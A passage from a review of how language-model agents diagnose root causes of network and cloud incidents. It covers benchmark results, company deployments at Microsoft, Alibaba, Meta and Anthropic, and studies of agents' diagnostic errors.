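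The number of fault incidents also fell by more than 60%, not counting failed fans, failed power supplies and device crashes. Su and colleagues describe no comparable group of links without OptiMIND, so other changes during those weeks may explain some of the fall.

### NIKA and its successors

Companies rarely release data on their network incidents, so public tests use emulated networks, in which real routing software runs in containers on an ordinary computer. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) introduces NIKA, a benchmark built this way. It has 640 incidents covering 54 types of fault, in networks modelled on data centres, campuses and internet providers. An agent gets more than 30 tools for probing the network, and has to notice that something is wrong and identify the faulty device and the cause.

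In their own trial on 150 of the incidents, GPT-5 noticed 89.0% of the faults, located 68.7% and named the cause of 55.3%. GPT-5-mini noticed 74.0%, located 36.0% and named the cause of 22.0%. As the networks grew from about 11 devices to about 101, the agents noticed faults about as often but had more trouble locating them.

Accuracy also depended on the type of fault. GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of overload faults. For overloads, it tended to give vague answers such as "transient congestion", even when error counters pointed to a more specific cause. Similarly, models in *Cloud-OpsBench* did worst on faults that slow a service down without breaking it.

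In *SADE*, Tseng and colleagues compared their own agent, also called SADE, with ReAct and Claude Code on 523 NIKA incidents, allowing each 20 calls to its model. ReAct is a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. SADE used the same model as Claude Code but follows a fixed procedure. It pings every host, inspects the devices layer by layer if the pings show nothing, matches the symptoms to a family of faults, and follows a checklist for that family.

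| | ReAct, GPT-5 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | SADE, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly whether a fault existed | 68% | 67% | 85% |
| Correct submissions | 268 (51%) | 271 (52%) | 382 (73%) |
| F1 for the root cause | 0.40 or 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Ran out of calls without an answer | 46 | 80 | 22 |
| Cost on a mid-sized network | $0.20 | $0.83 | $1.44 |

SADE leads partly because it finishes on time more often. Among the runs that produced an answer, SADE was right 76% of the time and Claude Code 61%.

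The scores are probably too low for all three agents, because NIKA sometimes fails to create the fault listed in its answer key. Tseng and colleagues found this problem among 39 runs of SADE on their practice incidents. Seventeen runs got the lowest of five marks, but after the researchers made sure that every fault was present, all 39 got the highest. They could not check the 523 test incidents by hand.

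SADE's result seems to contradict Bi and colleagues, who found that agents with a fixed procedure did worse than simple ones. One explanation is that the SADE team prepared with 108 NIKA incidents that covered 36 of the 54 types of fault. The test used different networks, but many of the faults were of familiar types. The advantage also disappeared on a new test that the same team built.

### Tickets that are wrong

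*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 trouble tickets for eight emulated networks. Eighty describe a real fault accurately, 24 name the wrong device, 24 give the wrong cause, and 72 report a fault in a network that is working properly. One ticket reports that a gateway drops out for a few seconds at random, when it never does. A language model marks each diagnosis from 0 to 1, with 70% of the mark for accuracy and 30% for the explanation.

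| Ticket | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Blames the wrong device | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Gives the wrong cause | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Reports a fault that doesn't exist | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

This time Claude Code beat SADE on every kind of ticket, though both used the same underlying model. A ticket gives the agent a starting point that NIKA doesn't, which may make a prescribed procedure less useful.

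Misleading tickets did little harm when the network had a real fault, because the agents found evidence of it and dropped the ticket's explanation. The agents did worse on healthy networks, where they usually disproved the reported symptom but kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to blame. Of the runs that gave an answer, SADE reported a fault in 24%, ReAct in 16% and Claude Code in 11%.

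The average rate of invented faults rose from 17% to 47% when the researchers rewrote the 72 false reports to be vaguer, with no definite theory, addresses or device names. Claude Code invented a fault in 74% of the runs it answered, and gave no answer in 49% of its runs. By contrast, the agents could fairly easily test and reject a confident false claim. Scores on ORCA-Bench, which covers cloud services, were also lowest for the vaguest reports. The researchers wrote the network tickets themselves, though, and real ones may differ.

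An accurate diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good repair. Protogeros et al. (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, tested nine models on 231 faulty configurations. GPT-5.2 scored 76.5 for locating the fault and 76.8 for diagnosing it, but succeeded on the whole task, which also required a repair that broke nothing else, only 25.5% of the time.

### Mobile networks

Diagnosis in mobile networks often starts with a drive test, in which a phone in a moving car records the signal and download speed. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, simulated such tests to build a set of problems called TeleLogs. Each problem contains the measurements and the antennas' settings, and the model picks which of eight listed causes made the speed fall below 600 megabits per second. A random guess is right 12.5%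 of the time.

In one example, the connection speed fell to 0.14 while the phone was connected to cell 919 and recovered after it switched to cell 737. The model that Sana and colleagues trained worked through a list of possible causes. It ruled out several because the car was moving slowly, the antenna was less than 100 metres away, and the phone had enough of the cell's capacity. Cells can interfere if their identifying numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 30, but these left 19 and 17. The remaining explanation was that a neighbouring cell offered a faster connection and the phone should have switched sooner.

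Without special training, the best reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, was right 33.8% of the time. Training on TeleLogs problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B, an older model of the same size, from 18.9% to 95.9%. The trained model still scored 93.2% when the researchers shuffled the numbering of the causes and the order of the tables, so it had not just memorised positions. But the training and test problems come from the same simulator, and faults in a real network can have causes that aren't among the eight.

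Sana and colleagues published these results in 2025 and tested only models with downloadable weights. Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* that structuring a model's reasoning around telecom evidence improves its accuracy on TeleLogs and another 5G dataset. *CTBench* (2026) tests agents on a more realistic task, troubleshooting a telecom network with equipment from several manufacturers.

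### Private incidents and emulated faults

The production figures are hard to compare. BiAn's first answer was right in 95.5% of 357 incidents. In *NetCause*, the study of large networks mentioned earlier, the first answer was right in 11 of 31. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for *NetCause* is wide, about 21% to 53%, but still far below BiAn's result. The gap could come from the systems, the incidents or the form of the answer, since BiAn only has to choose among six devices. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues point out that BiAn and similar tools at Meta and ByteDance were tested on private data, so outsiders can't run a current model on Alibaba's incidents to find out why.

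The public tests contain different faults from Alibaba's incidents. Alibaba sorts its incidents into failures of ports, line cards (the circuit boards that hold the ports), whole devices and network connections, which are largely hardware problems. NIKA runs on an emulated network, which has no such hardware, so it uses faults that software can imitate, such as wrong settings, blocked ports and overloaded hosts. An agent's score on NIKA is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle a failing line card.

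The production studies also don't show how often these tools raise false alarms. According to Tseng and colleagues, companies test them on incidents in which a fault exists. At Alibaba, BiAn starts after the monitoring system has found an anomaly, and BiAn always returns a ranked list of suspects. Its 95.5% result doesn't show how it would handle a mistaken complaint about a healthy network.

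## What have companies found on their own incidents?

Microsoft ran the first large test of language models on a company's own cloud incidents. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, collected 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services. They trained four OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation on older incidents, then had them write the root cause and mitigation for newer ones. The models received only the title and summary written when someone opened the incident, with no telemetry.

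In one example, a customer trying to attach a virtual machine to a workspace kept getting a connection timeout. According to the summary, the machine was inside a private network and the workspace was not. The recorded cause was that the product doesn't support this combination. An engineer who knows the product could work out the cause from the text alone.

Measures of similarity to the engineers' wording were not very informative. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, gave only 160 different answers to 2,621 incidents. It still scored 4.21 on BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of words, compared with 4.24 for the best OpenAI model.

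The researchers also approached the owners of 50 recent incidents, and 25 took part. Each owner picked the best of five suggestions from each OpenAI model and rated it from 1 to 5 for correctness. The GPT-3.5 model averaged 2.56 for root causes and 3.16 for mitigations, while RoBERTa averaged about 1.6 for both. Counting only the highest rating that any OpenAI model received on each incident raised the averages to 3.52 for root causes and 4.04 for mitigations. These higher averages overstate the models' usefulness, because the owners already knew the cause when they chose from 20 suggestions, while an on-call engineer would have to choose without knowing it.

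The standard for "correct" was also lenient, since an answer only had to be helpful and relevant compared with the real cause. In an example that Ahmed and colleagues present as a success, a power loss had brought down several virtual machines, and the model answered that a datacenter outage was affecting multiple services. The model suggested restarting the service, a mitigation that doesn't appear in the engineers' record.

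### The same task with public reports

CloudIR-Bench repeats the exercise with 950 public incident reports: 429 from Atlassian, 176 from Google Cloud, 144 from GitHub, 120 from Microsoft Azure and 81 from Google Workspace. Companies publish these reports after an incident ends, so Tran and colleagues removed any sentence in the summary that gave away the cause or the repair. Two people labelled each report independently. Their agreement on the cause and mitigation, measured by kappa, was high for the Google and Azure reports (about 0.9) but lower for GitHub and Atlassian (0.63–0.64), which supply 60% of the reports.

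The eight models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and six smaller ones with downloadable weights. On root causes, all eight scored between 77 and 82 out of 100 in every collection on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. GPT-4.1 led on three of the five collections. Giving it the five most similar past incidents raised its scores slightly, more for mitigations than for causes.

Tran and colleagues then checked three models' answers by hand for 25 incidents from each collection, a total of 375 root causes and 375 mitigations.

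| Result of the hand check | Root causes | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Right and precise | 7 | 8 |
| Right but missing details | 90 | 82 |
| Right overall, with a factual error | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong, with invented facts | 84 | 177 |
| Wrong, with faulty reasoning | 73 | 29 |
| Declined for lack of evidence | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong for another reason | 103 | 66 |

On average, the three models got 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the mitigations right, but they rarely identified them precisely. GPT-4.1 did much better than the others on mitigations (49 of 125 correct, against 28 and 20), but all three did about equally well on causes.

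The models sometimes had too little information to find the cause. In July 2022, Google's customers couldn't attach files to their support cases for five and a half hours. The model's answer was a fault in file uploading, probably in "the backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change to a load balancer, a program that spreads requests over many servers. Nothing in the summary pointed to a configuration change, so an engineer given the same few sentences might have done no better. Declining to answer would often have been right, but the models did so in only 16 of 375 cases.

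The models in CloudIR-Bench could probably read the incident reports well enough. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracting facts that reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google state outright, such as the service affected and the start time. Accuracy was between 75% and 95%, depending on the provider. A stronger model would probably guess better, but it still couldn't find a cause that isn't in the text.

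### Microsoft and Alibaba let the model see the evidence

RCACopilot, which Microsoft built next, collects the evidence before the model answers. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, describe how it works:

1. The type of alert selects a handler, a workflow that engineers built in advance for that alert.
2. The handler runs its queries and collects logs, metrics and traces.
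3. A language model condenses the results into a short summary.
4. A program finds past incidents with similar evidence. It favours recent ones, because incidents with the same cause tend to recur within a short time.
5. The model chooses the past incident most likely to have the same cause, or answers "Unseen incident" and names a new category. It also explains its choice.

In one incident, the alert showed only that a mail server couldn't connect to another server. The handler's results showed that the machine couldn't find the other server's address and had 15,276 network sockets open, most of them belonging to one program. The machine had run out of ports, the numbered endpoints that programs use to communicate. This had happened 27 times in a year, so RCACopilot had earlier examples to match it against.

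Chen and colleagues tested RCACopilot on about 163 incidents, a quarter of the 653 recorded in one year at an email service that delivers about 150 billion messages a day. Its micro-F1 was 0.766, which means it chose the right root cause category for about 77% of the incidents, since each had only one category. Its macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight however rare it is, was 0.533.

Micro-F1 can be much higher than macro-F1 when a tool misses rare causes. Suppose that 70 of 100 incidents are port shortages and the other 30 each have a cause that occurs only once. A tool that recognises all the port shortages and six of the other causes, and calls everything else a port shortage, has a micro-F1 of 0.76 but a macro-F1 of only 0.22. The gap between RCACopilot's two scores is smaller, but it suggests the same weakness with rare causes.

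Both the telemetry and the past incidents mattered. With only the alert's information, the micro-F1 was 0.379. GPT-4 scored 0.026 when given the collected telemetry but no past incidents. The labels must account for part of that low score, since a model can hardly guess that a team calls a certain problem "HubPortExhaustion".

Predicting an incident's category also falls short of diagnosing its cause. For an incident of a kind it hadn't seen before, RCACopilot proposed "I/O Bottleneck", and the engineers later categorized it as a full disk. Chen and colleagues fairly count this as close, but someone still had to find the full disk.

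More than 30 Microsoft teams had used the part of RCACopilot that collects data, a set of ordinary programs, for over four years. Only the email team had the part that predicts causes, which had been running for months. The engineers' feedback was mostly positive. Chen and colleagues say the system saves a significant amount of time but give no measurement.

*Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024), also from Microsoft, tested an agent that chose its own steps. The agent was ReAct, the same simple design as in the network tests, with no special training. The researchers ran it on a fixed set of past incidents, with and without the engineers' discussion comments. They then built a version for one team that used the team's own diagnostic tools. The study's field evidence is a single case study. Tran and colleagues adapted their categories of mistakes from this study.

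*RCAgent* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that Alibaba's cloud business deployed to diagnose jobs on its platform for Apache Flink, software that processes continuous streams of data. The agent runs on a model that Alibaba hosts itself, so the data stays inside the company. It did better than ReAct at predicting the cause, the solution, the supporting evidence and who was responsible, by both automatic measures and human judgement. It also did better on problems that the platform's existing diagnostic rules didn't cover.

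The survey *LLM-based event log analysis techniques* (2025) reports a "pass rate" of 99.38 for RCAgent and 86.33 for ReAct. In agent tests, a pass usually means that the run finished properly, so these figures probably don't measure how often the diagnoses were correct. RCAgent was right about half the time in Bi and colleagues' comparison, but those cases came from systems quite unlike Alibaba's, so the result is weak evidence about its accuracy on Flink incidents.

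### Two figures from Meta

Meta has published two accuracy figures of about 40% that measure different things. The earlier one, from *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024), is for a system that looks for the code change that caused an incident. It covers incidents in Meta's web code, which many teams keep in one shared repository.

A program first reduces thousands of recent changes to a few hundred, using clues such as who owns the code and which systems the incident affects. A language model then narrows these down in rounds. Each prompt shows it at most 20 changes, from which it picks five, and the rounds continue until only five changes are left. With 300 changes, the first round takes 15 prompts and leaves 75 changes, the second takes four prompts and leaves 20, and one last prompt picks the final five.

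In 42% of past investigations, the true cause was among the system's five suggestions. Picking five of the 300 candidates at random would include it in fewer than 2% of cases. However, the engineer still has to check the list, and the top suggestion was right at most 42% of the time. These results come from backtests in which the system had only the information available at the start of each investigation. This makes the test harder, since little is known then, and prevents later discussion from giving away the answer.

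The model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Meta trained it on about 5,000 examples from its past investigations and considered this training the main reason for the result. Meta also withholds low-confidence answers, so engineers see fewer but presumably better suggestions.

The second figure comes from a talk by a Meta engineer responsible for the systems that recommend posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to ZenML's summary of the talk, *AI Agents for Autonomous Incident Investigation and Mitigation in Large-Scale Infrastructure*, the agent's first hypothesis is right more than 40% of the time. This is a stronger claim than the 2024 one because it is close to first-answer accuracy and the incidents were live. The summary also reports that the time from detecting an incident to mitigating it fell by more than 60%, over more than 1,000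 incidents.

When an alert fires, the agent picks one of several hundred workflows that engineers have written, queries the data in parallel and ranks possible causes. It must link every claim to a query and its result, and leave out anything it can't cite. ZenML describes this as designing hallucination out of the system. Citations stop an agent from inventing data, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real graph.

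### A graph of past investigations, and a system that is mostly statistics

*SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Microsoft system that learns how engineers investigate incidents. The system reads the tickets of more than 1,300 database incidents from one year, including the engineers' notes and queries, and turns them into a graph of more than 10,000 nodes. A node can be a problem, such as queries timing out, or an action, such as running a particular query. Links record which problem causes another, which action resolves a problem and which action usually comes next.

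During a new incident, an agent searches the graph for similar problems and picks the most promising actions. A second agent adapts the queries to the right database and time, runs them and reports the results. If nothing in that part of the graph looks useful, the first agent moves to another part. Engineers can correct the graph, and later investigations use the corrections.

Microsoft uses SuperDRI in production, according to Zhu and colleagues. On 61 incidents that it had not learned from, the agent "reaches mitigation" in over 90% of cases. Its diagnostic queries are read-only, so this probably means that it recommended a mitigation, not that it restored the service. On average, 2.39 of its actions per incident matched what experts had done. That number is hard to interpret without the length of the experts' investigations, since 2.39 steps would be 80% of a three-step investigation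 but only 24% of a ten-step one.

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, relies much less on language models. Its engineers describe the system in CNCF's *The problem* (2026), on the website of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The system first uses traces to find the services involved in the failing requests, typically tens out of hundreds. Separate programs then look for anomalies in the metrics, logs and traces, mostly with simple statistics. Anomalies that occur within about five minutes of each other form a group, and the system scores each group on how closely its members cluster in time:

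time score = average, over all pairs of anomalies, of exp(−gap ÷ τ)

Here τ is a constant that the engineers choose. If τ is 60 seconds and three services fail at 15:24:00, 15:24:30 and 15:25:00, the gaps are 30, 30 and 60 seconds, and the score is 0.53. If each failure comes three minutes after the previous one, the score drops to 0.03. A second score is based on tracing the calls between services from the worst symptom back towards a possible origin. A service counts as a more likely cause if its trouble began before the services that call it had trouble.

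The inventory incident would be a hard test of this rule because inventory's last requests and cart's first errors were a second apart. With so little difference in timing, the result would depend on the map of calls and on whether the system treated a fall in requests as an anomaly.

The system then fills in a template that ends with a line such as "Confidence: 0.87". This number is a weighted sum of the two scores, so it doesn't mean that 87% of such answers are right. Atlassian records whether engineers accept or reject each hypothesis, so it could check how often they are right, but it has published no accuracy figure or recovery times. Atlassian uses an AI assistant to explain the hypotheses and recommend mitigations, and is still exploring whether a language model should direct the investigation.

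### Claude on call at Anthropic

Alex Palcuie, whose job at Anthropic is to keep its model Claude running, gave a talk called *Can Claude Fix Itself?* in London in 2026, about using Claude in live incidents. Palcuie answered no, and offered as evidence that Anthropic is still hiring reliability engineers.

Even so, Palcuie now turns to Claude before looking at the monitoring dashboards, because it gathers evidence faster than any person. On New Year's Eve, errors were rising on one of Anthropic's models. Claude found a failure in the image-processing code, then noticed that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, which belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created around the same time. The other 3,800 had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug and not called the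 account-abuse team.

Claude does worse when it has to explain a pattern. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes an answer, and it stores the intermediate results it needs in a cache. If Anthropic's servers lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again. On the graph, the number of requests roughly doubles when errors appear.

Each time, Claude attributed the increase in requests on the graph to a rise in demand and recommended adding servers. The lost cache had caused the extra requests, much as the first timeouts caused the retries in Clark and colleagues' test. Palcuie, who recognises the pattern from seeing the outage many times over the past year, has corrected Claude six or seven times. A note in Claude's instructions fixes this one case, but Palcuie expects Claude to keep mistaking correlation for cause in others.

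In written reviews, Claude also assembles the timeline well but settles quickly on one cause, and it lacks context such as why nobody ever tested the backup database. Palcuie's team now tells it to insert a "todo" wherever it is unsure, and the review isn't official until a person has resolved them all. Anthropic has released stronger models since the talk, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk.

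*Anthropic's Claude on call* covers a narrower use by the team that runs the company's automated building and testing of code. In one incident, about 44 tests on a new service stopped running. Claude traced this to a setting that someone had turned on that morning and said it was safe to undo. A colleague undid it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the tests were back to normal. Claude also logs the cause and fix of every resolved incident and reads the log at the start of each new one.

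Anthropic reports that half of Claude's first analyses appear within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and that the quickest have named the cause within four. It says that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time, but gives no accuracy rate. The page with these figures also advertises the product it describes.

### Who judged the answers, and compared with what?

Most of the judges worked for the company whose tool they were judging, which is hard to avoid because few outsiders understand the incidents. It also matters whether engineers determined the cause before seeing the tool's hypothesis. In Meta's 2024 backtests and Microsoft's test of RCACopilot, they had determined the causes without the tool's help. In live use, they see the hypothesis before they write down the cause. If they adopt it without checking it thoroughly, the official record will match the hypothesis even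 when it is wrong. The figure of over 40% for Meta's agent could be too high for this reason, and ZenML's summary doesn't explain how Meta decided which hypotheses were right.

The choice of incidents can also raise a score. Ahmed and colleagues dropped the incidents whose recorded cause was longer than 100 tokens, about 27% of the total, because such texts were hard to generate and to judge. Complicated incidents probably need longer explanations, so the study likely lost many of the hard ones. RCACopilot can only help if monitoring software raises an alert and somebody has built a handler for it, so it can't help with a vague customer complaint. Palcuie chose which stories to tell in the talk, although some of them show Claude failing.

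Claims about time savings are the hardest to judge. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* reports that the company's AI assistant found a root cause in 8 minutes, while the on-call engineer took 28. This is a vendor's account of a single incident, and it measures time to find the cause, not to restore service.

Meta's reduction of more than 60% does cover the time until mitigation, but diagnosis alone probably can't explain it. Incidents took nine hours on average before, so a 60% cut would save about five and a half hours. According to ZenML, engineers used to spend 30 to 45 minutes collecting data, which the agent does in a few minutes. Saving the full 45 minutes every time would cut the nine hours by about 8%. The rest may come from better hypotheses, mitigation advice based on past incidents, or other changes Meta made at the same time, such as investing in preventing the most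 costly kinds of failure.

Average repair times are also unstable, because a few incidents can last for days. Suppose a team has nine incidents of one hour and one of 81 hours, for an average of nine hours. If its next ten incidents all take one hour, the average falls by 89%, even though the team changed nothing. With a thousand incidents, a swing this large is less likely to happen by chance, but other changes besides the agent could still have affected the average.

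Automation can also save a lot of time without a language model. DrP, another Meta system, uses programs to automate investigations that on-call engineers had often done by hand or with improvised scripts (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, *DrP*, 2025). *Meta's DrP* (2025) reports that more than 300 teams use it for 50,000 analyses a day, and that it has reduced the average time to resolve incidents by 20–80%. A company that introduces an AI agent and automates its queries at the same time would need a separate comparison to know which of them helped.

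No cloud company appears to have published a controlled comparison of that kind, with the assistant randomly assigned to some incidents and not others. The closest is a test by Alibaba's network team, in which shadow engineers worked on the same incidents with and without BiAn. Until cloud companies run such trials, their claims about recovery time are best treated as unconfirmed.

In a fairly simple trial, a company could hide the assistant's hypotheses in a random half of its incidents and compare how long each half took to restore. It could also measure how much time engineers lose to wrong hypotheses, which worried one of the incident owners in Microsoft's 2023 study. If the first hypothesis is right 40% of the time and a right one saves an hour, the assistant saves an average of 24 minutes per incident before counting delays from wrong hypotheses. If each of the other 60% delays engineers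 by 40 minutes, the saving disappears.

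## How do wrong diagnoses come about?

An agent's record of each run can show where a diagnosis went wrong, which an accuracy score can't. It contains what the model wrote, which data it requested and what came back. Four research groups have studied such records and found many of the same errors, but they disagree about whether the model or the harness caused them.

### Five thousand runs on one ticketing system

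*Beyond Fault Localization* compares each agent's run with the path the fault took through the system. The researchers drew 500 cases from Fang and colleagues' TrainTicket set and prepared the hand-reviewed paths discussed earlier. They ran nine agents on every case, all with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. Four are general-purpose: Claude Code, the research assistants ThinkDepth.ai and AIQ, and TaskWeaver, which writes and runs code. The other five, including mABC and RCA-Agent, are designed for root cause analysis. The researchers also ran ThinkDepth.ai on every case with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 5,000 runs.

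| Agent (on Qwen unless stated) | First answer right | Cause two links from the alarm | Cause five links away | F1, services on the path | F1, links between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC | 42.6% | 53.3% | 42.9% | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| OpsAgent | 45.8% | 42.1% | 42.9% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| RCA-Agent | 46.6% | 58.6% | 19.0% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| GoS | 48.2% | 57.9% | 19.0% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| RCLAgent | 53.4% | 56.6% | 52.4% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
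| TaskWeaver | 65.2% | 79.6% | 33.3% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| AIQ | 77.6% | 86.8% | 42.9% | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | 79.2% | 85.5% | 57.1% | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Claude Code | 79.6% | 89.5% | 57.1% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| ThinkDepth.ai on Sonnet | 90.0% | 88.2% | 85.7% | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The three best agents on Qwen keep querying the telemetry as they learn more. Most of the others work under tighter limits. GoS, for example, chooses its hypotheses at the start, doesn't change them, and retrieves evidence in at most three steps. OpsAgent makes no queries because a program extracts the data beforehand. The ranking fits Bi and colleagues' finding that agents with simple harnesses beat agents with prescribed steps.

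Accuracy mostly fell as the chain from the cause to the alarm grew longer. Claude Code on Qwen dropped from 89.5% to 57.1%, while Sonnet barely dropped. The group with the longest chains is small, though. Its percentages fit a set of 21 cases, so one case changes accuracy by almost five points.

Each agent also had to report the fault's path, and F1 measures how much that path overlaps with the one in the answer key. It is twice the number of services or links the two paths share, divided by the number in one path plus the number in the other. In the inventory incident, the fault spread from inventory to cart and from cart to frontend. Suppose an agent lists all three services but draws the links as inventory to frontend and cart to frontend. Its F1 is 1 for services but 0.5 for links, because only one of its two links is right.

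Every agent did worse on links than on services. Even when ThinkDepth.ai named the right root cause, its F1 for links was 0.66 on Qwen and 0.67 on Sonnet. The stronger model found the cause more often, by 10.8 points, but when it did, it was no better at describing how the fault spread.

Wrong runs were also longer than right ones, with Claude Code averaging 62.7 rounds of queries when it failed and 51.3 when it succeeded. Hard cases probably take longer whatever the agent does, but failed runs also included more queries to services the fault had not affected. The two models used query results differently. Sonnet followed up on at least some of the affected services in the results in 54.3% of rounds, compared with 24.9% for Qwen.

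### Evidence that agents missed, misread or overrode

Two of the researchers then examined the 154 cases that ThinkDepth.ai got wrong, 104 on Qwen and 50 on Sonnet. For each type of fault, they listed the evidence that would confirm it and looked for where the run fell short. They sorted the errors into three groups: the agent never gathered the decisive evidence, gathered it but misread it, or let its own reasoning override the evidence.

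| Error | Sonnet's failed runs | Qwen's failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Never gathered** | | |
| No comparison with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| No test of the claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| No check of a named component's resources or restarts | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| No check whether similar components show the same signal | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| No look below the service level, such as at a pod or endpoint | 18.0% | 16.3% |
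| No check that the cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| **Misread** | | |
| Silence read as health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Loudest signal trusted (salience bias) | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Caller confused with callee | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| **Overridden** | | |
| Early hypothesis kept despite later evidence (anchoring) | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Fault state invented outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |
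| Source abandoned after an error or empty result | 0% | 12.5% |

The percentages add up to more than 400% for each model, so the average failed run contained more than four of these errors. A run with only one of them may often still reach the right diagnosis.

The researchers conclude that Qwen fails mainly by omission and Sonnet by misreading. That is true of the failed runs, but Sonnet had only 50 of them and Qwen had 104. Sonnet confused caller and callee in 86% of its failed runs and Qwen in 61.5%, yet Sonnet's count was lower, at 43 against 64. Only the invented state was more frequent with Sonnet, in 41 runs against 21. The stronger model mostly made fewer omissions. Failures with no check of a component's resources fell from 66 with Qwen to 17 with Sonnet, which fits the fact that Sonnet queried the resources of a named component in 82.8% of its runs and Qwen in 16.6%. On faults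 that exhaust a resource, Sonnet was right 94% of the time and Qwen 75%, but they were level on faults in web requests.

The two coders knew the right answer, so hindsight may have inflated the numbers in the table. The table would also mean little if successful runs contained just as many errors, so the researchers checked wrong and successful runs on 57 incidents from RCA-100 for eleven of the errors. The wrong runs contained 3.29 of them on average, and the successful runs 0.71.

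### Four of the errors in telemetry

Salience bias led to a wrong diagnosis in one case from the AIOps 2025 test set, whose online shop keeps its data on separate storage nodes. The fault slowed the disk of one node, tidb-tikv-0, and the only symptom was that the slowest requests elsewhere in the shop became even slower. ThinkDepth.ai, running on ByteDance's Doubao model, focused on the Ad service, which is always very noisy, and never examined the storage nodes. It also didn't compare the incident with a healthy period.

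| Component | Signal | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad service | Errors per minute | 410 | 432 | 1.05 times |
| Checkout service | Slowest 1% of requests | 0.3 s | 2.1 s | 7 times |
| Storage node | Time per disk write | 2 ms | 48 ms | 24 times |

An agent that reads only the "during" column sees hundreds of errors in the Ad service and a disk latency of 50 milliseconds. If it also reads the "before" column, it can rule out the Ad service. Gong and colleagues' agents made a related mistake on ORCA-Bench by often settling on the most visible symptom.

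An example of anchoring comes from the instructions that Riddell and colleagues wrote for the language model that judged their runs. An agent suspects that Redis, a program that keeps data in memory for quick access, is running out of room and evicting entries. It later checks Redis and finds it normal, but the final answer still blames the evictions. The later check may have cost a whole round of the investigation, and it changed nothing. (Riddell and colleagues call this error a failure to update belief, and keep "anchoring" for an agent that never considers a second explanation. The two often look alike from outside.)

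A service that has stopped reporting can look healthy because many queries count bad events. During the inventory incident, a query for inventory's errors returns zero, as it would on a healthy day, and only the collapse in requests distinguishes the incident from normal operation. A flat line on a chart can likewise mean a steady service or a broken one that no longer sends data.

The most common error in Sonnet's failures was confusing the caller with the callee. Both services in a call write telemetry, but they describe different things. For example, the refusal lines in the cart service's log describe the inventory service, so an agent that blames whichever service's log contains the error will wrongly blame cart.

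Timings can mislead because the caller measures from sending a request until the reply arrives, while the callee measures only the time it spends working on the request. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the frontend recorded 48,213 milliseconds for a call to the recommendation service, which itself recorded 2 milliseconds. Taken separately, the first number makes the frontend look slow and the second makes the recommendation service look healthy. Together they show that about 48 seconds were spent between the two. The fault was packet loss at one recommendation pod, recommendationservice-2.

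### Evidence that gets buried

The agent in that case had both timings but still wrongly named the product catalog as the cause and ranked the faulty pod seventh. The customer's request had called the catalog eight times, through three different pods, and each call took 4 to 10 milliseconds. But the agent looked up logs and metrics for everything the request had touched, so it got three times as many results for the catalog as for the faulty pod. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model chose the service that took up the most space in its notes.

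One study reviewed 100 cases from the 2022 AIOps contest in which a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and querying, had failed. In 57, the agent stopped too early, at a symptom or an intermediate service. In the other 43, it had come across evidence of the true cause but ranked that cause below something else (35 cases) or left it out (eight cases). So in at least two out of five of these failures, the agent did not need to collect more data.

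Riddell and colleagues found something similar when they withheld one kind of alert at a time. Without metrics, the models' accuracy at locating the fault typically fell by 7 to 15 points. Without traces, the models often did better, and their accuracy at naming both the component and the fault type rose by up to about 6 points. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models tended to follow the calls in them while ignoring other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine. These were small or older models, and current ones may well handle traces better.

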